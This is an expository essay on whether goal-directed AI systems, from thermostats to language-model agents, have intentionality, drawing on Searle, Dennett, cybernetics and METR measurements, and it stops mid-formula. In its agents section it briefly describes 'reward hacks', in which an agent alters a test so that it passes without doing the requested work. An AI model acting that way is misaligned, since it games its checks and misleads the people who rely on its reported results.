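# Goal-directed AI systems and whether their intentionality is self-evident

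## What intentionality means and what the two arguments claim

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it will snow tomorrow is about tomorrow's weather, while the snow itself is not about anything. Philosophers have long treated intentionality as central to what a mind is, and for decades they have argued over whether a computer could have it. That debate now includes language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on a very large body of writing, and the agents built from them, which act over many steps. Some people think these systems plainly have intentionality, either because they pursue goals or because they produce results more complex than anything people put in. Critics reply that a machine could do both without any of its states being about anything.

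The word "intentionality" comes from the Latin for pointing or aiming, and medieval philosophers first used it in this sense. Franz Brentano brought it back in 1874. He wrote that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself." In judgment something is affirmed or denied, in love something is loved, and in desire something is desired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry identifies three theses in this passage: mental states are directed at things other than themselves; those things have a peculiar status, since they need not exist; and all and only mental states have intentionality. Brentano added that no physical phenomenon shows anything like it, which would rule out computers. But this would also rule out brains, so anyone who thinks the mind is physical has to reject that claim. Without it, the definition neither includes nor excludes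 machines.

Mental states can be about things that do not exist, which matters more for AI than it may seem to. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, add beliefs about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once took to explain burning, and the wish for a two-ton diamond. Such states are about the things themselves rather than ideas in the person's head, since someone who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea and still lacks the diamond. A goal, too, is usually something absent, a state of affairs that does not exist yet and may never exist. It cannot have caused the system's state about it, so any account of how that state came to be about the goal has to do without that causal link.

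A belief, a map and a thermometer illustrate what might count as intentionality. In an example from *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026), a person sees a dog in a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard". If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. A map of California can also be wrong about California, but only because people draw and read it as a map. If a thermometer shows 22°C in a colder room, Keshet holds that it has malfunctioned, not made a mistake, and that its reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a mercury column does have a low degree of intentionality, because its height varies with temperature by a law of nature whether or not anyone looks.

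The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two difficulties with Dretske's view. First, beliefs can be wrong, but a lawful correlation leaves little room for error. Second, lawful correlation is too coarse. If air pressure varies with temperature by law, a thermometer's column indicates pressure as much as temperature, whereas a person can have a belief about one and none about the other.

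### Intention and intentionality

An intention is a state of being set on doing something, such as going to the bakery this afternoon. It has intentionality, or aboutness, because it is about the trip. Beliefs, hopes and fears also have intentionality, but they involve no plan. Someone can believe that the bakery is closed without intending to do anything. The distinction is harder to follow in English because the adjective "intentional" is used for both nouns. A footnote in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) explains that the word sometimes concerns aboutness and sometimes doing something on purpose.

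Elizabeth Anscombe's shopping list example shows how goals and beliefs relate differently to the world. A shopper carries a list of groceries, and a detective who follows the shopper writes down what goes into the bag. Both lists are about groceries. If the bag doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper has bought the wrong things, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has written the wrong thing down. Beliefs work like the detective's list, since they should match the world, while desires, intentions and any other states that represent goals work like the shopper's list, since the world should come to match them.

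*The structure of intentional action*, by Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, distinguishes detecting intentionality as "directedness" from detecting intentions as "directedness toward a goal". Talk about AI often conflates the two and adds a further sense of "directed". For example, someone might argue that a program is directed at winning, so it is directed at something, and since being directed at something is having intentionality, the program has intentionality. In the first step, "directed" may describe only where a process tends to end up, but in the step about intentionality it describes what a state is about. It would be a further mistake to conclude from this argument that the program intends to win.

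A thing can reliably head towards an outcome without containing any state about that outcome. Searle remarks in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that one could describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the centre of the earth and following the rule S = ½gt² to get there (S is the distance fallen, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time). Yet nobody supposes that the stone contains a state about the earth's centre. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is less clear-cut. People say that it wants to win and places stones where it believes they are most useful, which Bridewell regards as loose and metaphorical talk. But whether or not anything inside the program corresponded to a desire, Lee Sedol, who played a match against it, could predict its moves only by asking what a rational opponent trying to win would do. One move still surprised him because it looked irrational.

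### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

Searle uses three sentences to distinguish three cases. When someone says "I am thirsty" and it is true, they report a real state in themselves, which involves a desire to drink. Someone who says "My lawn is thirsty" reports no such state in the lawn. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really means that the speaker is very thirsty, but it has that meaning because French speakers use it that way.

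The speaker's thirst has original intentionality, which Searle calls "intrinsic". Its aboutness does not come from an interpreter or designer. The French sentence has derived intentionality, as do maps, road signs and portraits, because its aboutness depends on the minds of its makers or users. The lawn has only as-if intentionality, which Searle insists "is not a kind" of intentionality. It is a convenient way of speaking that does no harm unless someone takes it literally. Searle says the same of a thermostat that "perceives" a change in temperature.

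Dennett and Haugeland ask whether a computer's aboutness is derived. They begin with an encyclopedia, whose aboutness is plainly derived, and imagine loading it into a machine that answers questions. The machine still seems to be a tool. They then consider a chess computer, which has the goal of beating its opponent and has internal states that represent the position on the board. Most people will say that the goal and the states are derived too, because the machine is our toy. They call this reasoning persuasive but "not really an argument", and they test it on a vending machine.

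Suppose a machine accepts American quarters. When a coin of the right size and weight drops in, the machine enters a state, Q, that means roughly "genuine U.S. quarter here now". Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 were struck from the same stock as American quarters and also trigger Q. If the Panamanian owners chose the machine to detect their coins, Q now means "quarter-balboa", even though nothing inside the machine has changed, and an American quarter that triggers Q counts as an error. What Q is about depends entirely on what people have selected the machine to do.

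Nearly everyone accepts this about vending machines, and Dennett says it is also true of people. Suppose Jones, who knows horses, travels to another planet and sees an animal that looks like a horse but belongs to a different species, which only a trained biologist could tell apart from horses. Does Jones wrongly believe that he sees a horse, or rightly believe that he sees one of the local animals? Believers in original intentionality, among whom Dennett counts Jerry Fodor, Dretske, Tyler Burge, Saul Kripke and Searle, think there must be a fact about which state Jones is in, even if nobody could discover it. Dennett thinks there need be no such fact, and lists Ruth Millikan, Donald Davidson and Richard Rorty as allies. On his view, a shopping list held in memory has the same status as one on paper.

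The significance of saying that AI systems have intentionality depends on this dispute. If derived intentionality is enough, the claim is true but hardly worth arguing for, because a chatbot's sentence about Paris is about Paris at least in the way that a printed sentence is. The contested claim is that AI systems have original intentionality. Keshet denies that language models have it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks in treating such models as human, finds no strong evidence that they have the intentionality people attribute to them.

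The survey does discuss an intermediate position. Grindrod, who applies Millikan's theory of language to these models, holds that they produce words by exploiting a mapping between their internal states and external states of affairs, and that the words therefore carry linguistic intentionality. The survey responds that this would be a fact about the words and would not show that the model has mental states. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for both silicon and biological tissue. This treats machines and people alike, as Dennett's view does, but it does not give machines the original intentionality that Searle ascribes to a thirsty person.

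### What "self-evident" could mean

Philosophers use "self-evident" in a narrower sense than most people do. Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, quotes Robert Audi's definition of a self-evident truth as one for which adequate understanding "is sufficient justification" for belief. Anyone who properly understands such a claim is entitled to accept it without further evidence. They may still not accept it, so disagreement alone does not show that a claim is not self-evident. Some obvious truths are not self-evident. It is obvious that there are mountains in Switzerland, but nobody could learn this just by understanding the sentence.

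Audi thinks that some substantial moral principles pass the test. Stratton-Lake doubts it, and argues that understanding a proposition can justify believing it only if the proposition is analytic, meaning true because of what it means. Belief in any other proposition, he argues, needs support from something that makes the proposition more likely to be true. Applied to AI, the strict claim would be that anyone who understands "goal-directed" and "about" can see from the meanings of the words that a goal-directed system has states that are about something.

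People who call the intentionality of AI systems self-evident may mean only that they can see it in the behaviour. When an agent fails at something, tries another way and succeeds, its purpose looks as plain as a dog's. This view has some support from Searle, who holds that people do not ordinarily treat a dog's consciousness as a hypothesis. But he also holds that behaviour is relevant only because of its connection with the causal structure of other organisms, which a data centre does not share. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), attributing intentions even to animals helps to predict what they will do but does not establish that they have any. At best, then, the intentionality of AI systems is obvious from observation, as the existence of the Swiss mountains is.

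A more careful version is that intentionality is the best explanation of the behaviour. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, compares it with gravity. Physicists believe in gravity because assuming it explains so much, and there may be equally good reason to believe that a system is an agent with beliefs and desires. List's method is Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. Dennett at times defines an intentional system as one for which this strategy succeeds, whereas List treats success as an indicator of intentionality, as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. List also cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who call it "largely an empirical matter" whether AI systems have beliefs. That seems right, and it means that on this version intentionality is not self-evident in the strict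 sense, because a better explanation could replace the current best one.

### The argument from goals

The argument runs as follows.

1. Some AI systems run goal-directed processes.
2. Whatever is directed at a goal has states about that goal.
3. So some AI systems have states about something, which is to say that they have intentionality.

The premise that AI systems pursue goals is the easier one to find support for. List quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who write in their standard textbook that such systems "adapt to change, and create and pursue goals". List's own definitions come closest to supporting the step from goals to aboutness. List defines a desire as a representation of a target state to be achieved (or a ranking of such states), and an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed manner on the basis of beliefs and desires. List concludes that there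 are good reasons to view many AI systems as agents in this sense.

Each premise is easier to establish under a different sense of "goal-directed." If the term implies a desire that represents the goal, then anything goal-directed has states about its goal by definition. But then saying that AI systems run goal-directed processes assumes that they have such desires, which is what the argument needed to show. If a goal-directed process is merely one that tends to bring about a certain result and adjusts when conditions change, many machines qualify, but it no longer follows by definition that they represent anything. The conclusion is self-evident only if both premises are evident under the same sense of the term. List does not claim that they are, and instead offers explanatory success as evidence.

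*AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, examining what each of several theories of belief and desire implies for language agents. It finds it hard to resist the conclusion that they have both on Fodor's account. They also qualify under a theory that defines beliefs and desires wholly by dispositions to behave and think. They may not qualify under psychofunctionalism, which ties mental states to the particular inner organisation that psychology finds in humans, because their own inner organisation is so different. The paper concludes that "a wide range of accounts" allow such systems to have beliefs and desires. This is a serious argument, and it depends on which theory of mind is true.

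### The argument from complexity

The other argument works by elimination.

1. The outputs of some AI systems exceed their inputs in complexity.
2. No human intended the excess.
3. Only the system's own intentionality could account for it.
4. So these systems have intentionality.

The biologist Michael Levin defends something close to the claim about outputs. In *Free lunches*, he says that "what we get out is often much more than what we've put in," and that this surplus occurs in machines as well as in cells and tissues. He bases the remark on an experiment with very simple programs. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) studied algorithms that put a list in order and reported "unexpected competencies" in them. They present these algorithms as a minimal model of basal intelligence, or intelligence in its most elementary forms. The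 finding lends some support to the premise that no human intended the surplus, though a programmer can intend a result without expecting to get it.

The premise that only the system's own intentionality could explain the surplus does not come from Levin, who traces the surplus to a latent "Platonic space" of structures that both cells and machines give access to. Someone could accept that explanation, however strange, along with both premises about the outputs, and still deny that the machine has any states about anything. Because the argument depends on there being no other explanation, one workable alternative is enough to defeat it.

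The distinction between intention and intentionality matters here too. The humans did not intend to produce the extra complexity, and the argument is that the machine therefore has intentionality, meaning states that are about something. An unintended result needs a cause, but the absence of a human plan does not show that the cause must include a state about that result.

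## How goal-directed processes work, from thermostats to language-model agents

Some AI systems certainly run goal-directed processes in the weaker sense of "goal-directed", which does not imply a desire, but so do household thermostats. Depending on the system, the goal may be a position on a dial, a line of code, a signal used only during training, or a sentence that a user typed. The second premise of the argument from goals, that a system with a goal has states about that goal, is more plausible for some of these mechanisms than for others.

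### Negative feedback

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20°C. The thermostat measures the room's temperature and compares it with the setting. It switches the heater on when the room cools to 19.5°C and off when the room reaches 20.5°C. The gap between these two temperatures keeps the heater from constantly switching on and off. As the heater warms the room, the sensor's reading changes, and the thermostat compares it with the setting again. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response opposes the change that triggered it. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker starts to howl.

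The thermostat's goal is the setting on its dial, which a person chose. A toilet tank has no such explicit setting. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, describes how a float falls as the tank empties, which opens a valve, and then rises with the incoming water until the valve closes. Most tanks have a line marking the right level, but the line has no effect on the valve. The level depends on where the float sits on the link that connects it to the valve. Someone could call that position a record of the desired level, but it is also just part of the filling mechanism.

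*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) used feedback to explain purpose, and proposed classifying behaviour solely by an object's inputs and outputs. The idea grew out of wartime work. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a current state and an intended one.

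The 1943 classification divides behaviour in four steps:

- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if not. A thrown object moves passively.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". Otherwise it is random.
- Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog does not, because it is over before the snake's eyes could correct it.
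- Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object heads for where the goal is going to be. A cat runs towards the place the mouse will reach, whereas an amoeba just follows the source it reacts to.

Prediction can be first-order, second-order or higher. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. The paper does not discuss thermostats, but a thermostat with its heater would count as active, purposeful, feedback-controlled and non-predictive.

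Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that only some machines are purposeful. People design a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock serves its designer's purpose, but its movement doesn't work towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. They call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", meaning that seeking the target is part of how it works. Searle's "intrinsic" intentionality is a different property, and the example doesn't show that the torpedo has it.

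The best-known claim in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back". This seems to contradict the paper's own category of purposeful behaviour without feedback, which includes a snake striking at a frog. The paper explains that some signal from the goal is needed "at some time", and the snake does see the frog before it strikes. But the paper also mentions a machine set to run into a light that it cannot detect. That machine never receives a signal from its goal. The person who aimed it did, so either the machine's purpose belongs to that person or the claim is false.

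The theory is more impressive in explaining failure. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly, overshoot further the other way and finally miss. People with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, fail in a very similar way when they lift a glass of water. Their hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison supports the idea that machines and animals can share a control mechanism, but it gives no evidence about representation because the method does not consider internal organisation.

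### Taylor's criticism and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the theory seven years later in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). One of his smaller objections was to Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. Under that definition, a still object shows "behavior" whenever the things around it move. A more serious objection was that it is hard to identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly relying on human purposes. Suppose a torpedo misses a ship and runs into a sandbank. It has reached a definite final position with respect to the sandbank, but people say the ship was its goal partly because they know what torpedoes are for.

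The 1943 theory defines a goal as a relation to "another object or event", so its defenders have a good answer in this case: the torpedo turned when the ship turned. That answer fails if there was never a ship, because when a torpedo circles in an empty sea there is no such object. Yet people often search for things that don't exist, and their searches are still purposeful.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, a reply to Taylor's many objections to their original paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagine a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. In the passage, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls were steering instead of a person. It may make no difference to predicting where the car will go. But a human driver also has a belief about who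 the man is and a desire to hit him, and the example does not show that the mechanical controls have either.

Taylor's account ties purpose to belief and desire. It also has an advantage in the first-person case, since people can usually tell what they are trying to do without watching their own behaviour. On this account, tracking a machine's movements is not enough to establish that it is purposeful. It may be enough on Rosenblueth and Wiener's account, but then calling the machine purposeful does not imply that any of its states is about anything.

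### Search over possible actions

A thermostat reacts to an error that already exists, whereas a search program works out what each available action would lead to before it acts. For example, a program might control a counter in a corridor of four cells, A, B, C and D, with an exit at D. The counter starts in A and can move one cell left or right at each step. The program is given the counter's position, the rules for moving, and a goal test, "is this cell D?". It calculates where each move would take the counter and applies the test to the result. If the test fails, it continues searching from that cell. The counter doesn't move until the program has found that three moves to the right lead to D.

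A programmer wrote the goal into the test. If the programmer changes D to B, the next run produces a single move to the right. Unlike the earlier mechanisms, this one has a distinct part that specifies a state of affairs that does not yet exist, so it is a better candidate than the float in the tank for having a state about its goal. This leaves open whether the symbol "D" is about the exit in its own right or only because the programmer uses it that way.

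A search like this doesn't need a signal from the exit while it plans. If someone blocks cell C after the program has chosen its moves, the counter will run into the obstacle unless the program checks the new position and searches again. Most practical systems therefore combine search with feedback. They plan, act, observe the result and plan again.

In chess, no program can search every line of play to the end. If each position allows about 30 moves, looking ahead two moves for each side means 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. So the program stops early and scores each position it reaches, for example by adding up the pieces, with nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. It picks the move that leaves it with the best score if the opponent makes the reply that is worst for it. The designer wants checkmate, but the program mostly compares scores, so a poor scoring rule can lead it to capture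 pieces even when doing so loses the game. AlphaGo, which plays Go, estimated its chances of winning with neural networks trained on earlier games instead of a handwritten scoring rule.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions to take from a numerical reward. At each step it is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. Training looks for a policy with a high discounted return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

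G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ is the reward for the step after that, and γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 if it comes at the next step, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later.

Suppose the program in the same corridor now has no goal test and no rules for moving. It receives a reward of 1 when the counter enters D, which ends the attempt, and 0 for any other step. At first the counter moves at random. When it steps from C into D, the program records a value of 1 for moving right in C. On a later attempt the counter moves from B to C. That step has a reward of 0, but the best available value in C is 1, so the program records 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for moving right in B. The values spread backwards from the exit one cell at a time, so moving right in A then gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

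During this training the program compares its old estimate for an action with a new one, made up of the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the next cell. It then moves the old estimate towards the new one. This is itself a kind of negative feedback, with the error in the estimate playing the part of the temperature error. Once the estimates settle, they are as follows (moving left in A leaves the counter where it is):

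| Cell | Value of moving left | Value of moving right | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.729 | 0.81 | right |
| B | 0.729 | 0.9 | right |
| C | 0.81 | 1 | right |

Someone can now delete the reward and all the values, leaving only the first and last columns, which read "A: right, B: right, C: right". The counter still reaches the exit from every cell, and if someone pushes it from C back to A, it moves right again. This meets the definition of a goal-directed process, because it tends towards a result and adjusts to a disturbance. Yet D, the exit and the reward appear nowhere in the table. The reward can't be worked out from the table either, because a penalty of 1 for every step before the exit would have produced the same three entries.

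The table also shows that this program, unlike the search program, must be retrained when the goal changes. If someone moves the exit to A, the search program needs only a new goal test to change course, while the stored policy keeps sending the counter right.

This is a problem for the second premise of the argument from goals. A defender could reply that the table as a whole represents the exit, or that its entries are about the exit because of its training history. Either reply may be correct, but showing that requires a theory of representation, not just an understanding that the process is goal-directed.

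### Language-model agents

A table is feasible for three cells but not for all the texts a language model might have to continue. The model instead uses a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values called weights. In pretraining, the model takes in a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that follows. If the text is "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6, its error is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. At 0.9, the error would be about 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over an enormous amount of text. At this stage, accurate prediction is the only goal the developers have specified, and it is part of the training procedure.

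Developers then train the model on tasks with reinforcement learning. The model might attempt a programming problem several times while an automatic test gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Training changes the weights to make the choices in successful attempts more likely. In the terms used for the corridor, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and notes that the method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

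Developers turn a model into an agent by adding a program that gives the model tools and manages the loop. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, calls this program a scaffold. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a calendar program that crashes on dates before 1970. The scaffold sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model produces a command that runs the calendar program. The scaffold executes the command and adds the error message to the model's input text. The model then uses this longer text to produce an edit to the code. The scaffold runs the tests, one fails, and the scaffold adds that result to the text. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or text.

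The stated goal is in the prompt, the text that the model receives. Changing the request makes the model pursue a different result with the same weights, which is impossible with the corridor table. But the prompt has this effect only because of the weights. Training rewarded the model for producing the result each task asked for, so it favoured weights that make the model's actions depend on the request. A basic scaffold does not compare the present state of the calendar program with the state the user wants. If such a comparison takes place, it happens inside the model, where researchers can look for it by examining the model's internal activity.

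An agent can also obtain the score for a task without doing what was requested, for instance by altering a test so that it passes. METR checks its test runs for these "reward hacks". Such an agent still reliably brings about a result, but not the one requested in the prompt.

Agents can now keep such processes going through long pieces of work. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent has an even chance of completing. METR has skilled professionals do most of the tasks to see how long they take, has the agent attempt each task several times, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

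probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half. The horizon measures human working time, not the agent's, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR gives a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model it added to its measurements in August 2025. By May 2026 it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported for METR that public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the length of task that leading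 models could complete had doubled every four months in METR's original plot. The November update, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Equal proportional increases in the horizon do not always represent equal progress either. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

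METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. Success at such work is strong evidence that agents adjust to what they find. Agents do worse when success depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Both findings concern what agents accomplish, and a time horizon of any length is compatible with more than one account of what, if anything, agents' internal states are about.

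### Whose goal is it?

In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that the new theory confused serving a purpose with having one. In his view, a living thing has a stake in what it does because it must keep exchanging material with its surroundings to stay in existence. Food matters to an animal because the animal needs it. A machine exists whether or not it is running, so nothing is at stake for it when it hits or misses its target. A torpedo, for example, gains nothing by hitting a ship, since the explosion destroys it. Jonas also thought that explaining animals in terms of sensing and moving leaves out the need and feeling that connect the two.

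A robot that has to find a charging point before its battery runs out does not obviously meet Jonas's requirement, though it seems to have more of a stake than a torpedo does. If its battery goes flat, someone can recharge it next week, whereas a starved animal cannot start again. It is also unclear whether the requirement has much to do with intentionality. People have plenty of beliefs in which they have no stake, such as beliefs about the number of moons of Jupiter, and those beliefs are still about Jupiter. Jonas gives a reason to doubt that a machine's goals are its own. Concluding that none of its states is about anything requires the further premise that aboutness depends on need.

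In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Elena Popa accepts that AI systems can pursue goals without human intervention and even set some themselves. But Popa argues that any goals they set are sub-goals, which serve higher-level goals that people set through a research programme. Popa's main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. When the information is ambiguous, the software may overestimate the risk of self-harm. Popa argues that the software's internal workings alone cannot explain this choice, which makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help.

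Popa allows such systems a minimal kind of agency, which requires only that something distinct from its environment acts by itself according to a goal or norm. It does not require mental representations. An animal can have survival as a goal without being able to represent survival, and an AI system can likewise follow its designers' goal without representing it. If this is right, the second premise of the argument from goals is false as a general claim, because some goal-directed agents have no states about their goals.

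The claim about origins is less decisive. It works well for Popa's purpose, which is to show that people are responsible for an AI system's failures, but the origin of a goal does not settle what the system's states are about now. A new employee may get a sales target from a manager and still have beliefs about the target and intend to meet it. Popa would point out that a person also has goals of their own, which in Popa's view an AI system does not. That difference is real, but it concerns who owns the goal, and a state can be about a goal that belongs to someone else. The origin of a language-model agent's goals is also more complicated, because the immediate goal often comes from a user the researchers have never met.

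Even if every goal in an AI system traces back to people, the mechanisms differ in where the goal sits while the system is running:

| Mechanism | What goes in | What the system compares | Where the goal sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature and the dial setting | The temperature with the setting | In the setting, which the user chooses on a dial that the designer provides |
| Search program | Current position, rules for moving and a goal test | Predicted positions with the goal test, or with one another by score | In the test or scoring rule, which usually comes from the designer |
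| Reinforcement learning, during training | States, actions and rewards | Old estimates of value with new ones | In the reward |
| Stored corridor policy, after training | Current cell | Nothing | Nowhere explicit; the reward survives only as its effect on the table (in a neural network, on the weights) |
| Language-model agent | Prompt, tool results and the text so far | Nothing in a basic scaffold; possibly something inside the model | In the prompt, which guides action only because of the weights |

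## Attributing goals from behaviour

Anyone can inspect a thermostat or a table of three moves and see where its goal is stored, if it is stored at all. A large language model has too many weights for that, so people usually judge what it is trying to do by watching its behaviour. Dennett thought that a system really has beliefs and goals if people can reliably predict it by attributing them to it. If he is right, the second premise of the argument from goals needs no evidence from inside the machine.

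### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, people use its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as when they work out where a ball will land. From the design stance, they assume that it will work as designed. They expect an alarm clock to ring at seven, for instance, without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, they ignore both the physics and the design and treat the thing as a rational agent:

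1. Decide to treat the system as rational.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

The agent repairing a calendar program has just received a message that one test failed, so it ought to believe that the repair is incomplete. The user asked for a working program, so the agent ought to want one. An observer who knows nothing about neural networks can predict that the agent, if rational, will look at the failing test and edit the code again. If the agent alters the test instead, the prediction fails, but the observer can revise the attributed desire and say that the agent wants to pass the tests. This flexibility is useful but also a weakness, because with enough revisions any behaviour will fit some desire.

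Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971). His later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), counts any system that people can predict and explain in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". His 2009 formulation, which List quotes, requires the system to be "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. Those adverbs exclude many things, including a lectern, which was Dennett's example. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and could correctly predict that it will not move. But everyone knew that already, and the attribution yields no other predictions.

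Dennett's position became stronger over time. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), by the philosopher Stephen Stich, quotes an early passage in which the question of what is an intentional system is "settled pragmatically, without reference to whether the object really has beliefs". On that version, some computers are undeniably intentional systems, but calling them that leaves open whether they believe anything. Dennett later held that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if attributing beliefs and goals to it predicts its behaviour well. The early claim is hard to dispute, but only the later one would give AI systems intentionality. The later claim is a theory of what belief is, and someone could understand it and still reject it.

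Dennett also denied that the patterns exist only in the observer's mind. He imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. A woman's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians would need an enormous calculation to make the same prediction, and the human's success would seem miraculous to them. They would have missed a real pattern, because the car would still have arrived if the physical events leading up to it had differed in countless ways.

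### Explanatory success as evidence

Followers of Dennett may see little left to discuss once they know how well the intentional stance works for a system. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post that applies Dennett's book to AI safety, recommends that people stop arguing about whether future systems will "be agents". List wants to keep that question. He argues that if predictability makes something an agent, agency seems to depend largely on the observer. List therefore treats predictive success only as an indicator of agency, and an especially good one where the stance is needed to explain the system's behaviour.

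List argues that attributing goals to a system can be necessary because the system can be described at different levels. A computer is a set of circuits at one level and is running a spreadsheet at a higher level, and software engineers need the second description. Likewise, when a person raises an arm to vote "yes" in a committee meeting, the movement has a cause in the brain, but the exact pattern of neurons is too specific to explain it well. The intention to vote "yes" is a better explanation because it makes a difference to whether the arm goes up. The arm would have stayed down without that intention, and would still have gone up with it in other similar circumstances. If an AI system's goals make the same kind of difference to its actions, List thinks that citing them is more than a figure of speech.

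The thermostat is a problem for this test because its setting also makes a difference to what the heater does. List excludes it on the separate ground that an intentional description has to be clearly superior to the alternatives, and a mechanical description of a thermostat is just as good and arguably simpler. List says the same about a chess computer, which someone could describe as a rule that maps each board position to the next. But List concedes in a footnote that if people can state this rule only by referring to what the program is maximising, their description may still involve a goal.

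The requirement of clear superiority raises a difficulty for AI. Intentional explanations of language-model agents may be indispensable now only because nobody understands the networks well enough, and it would be odd if an agent lost its beliefs when researchers learned more about it. List could reply that explaining the agent's behaviour by its goals would still be better, as it would be for the voter even if neuroscience were complete. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about future explanations, and it could hold for some systems and not others.

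### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some degree of competence, than by guessing at random. They call the answer maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

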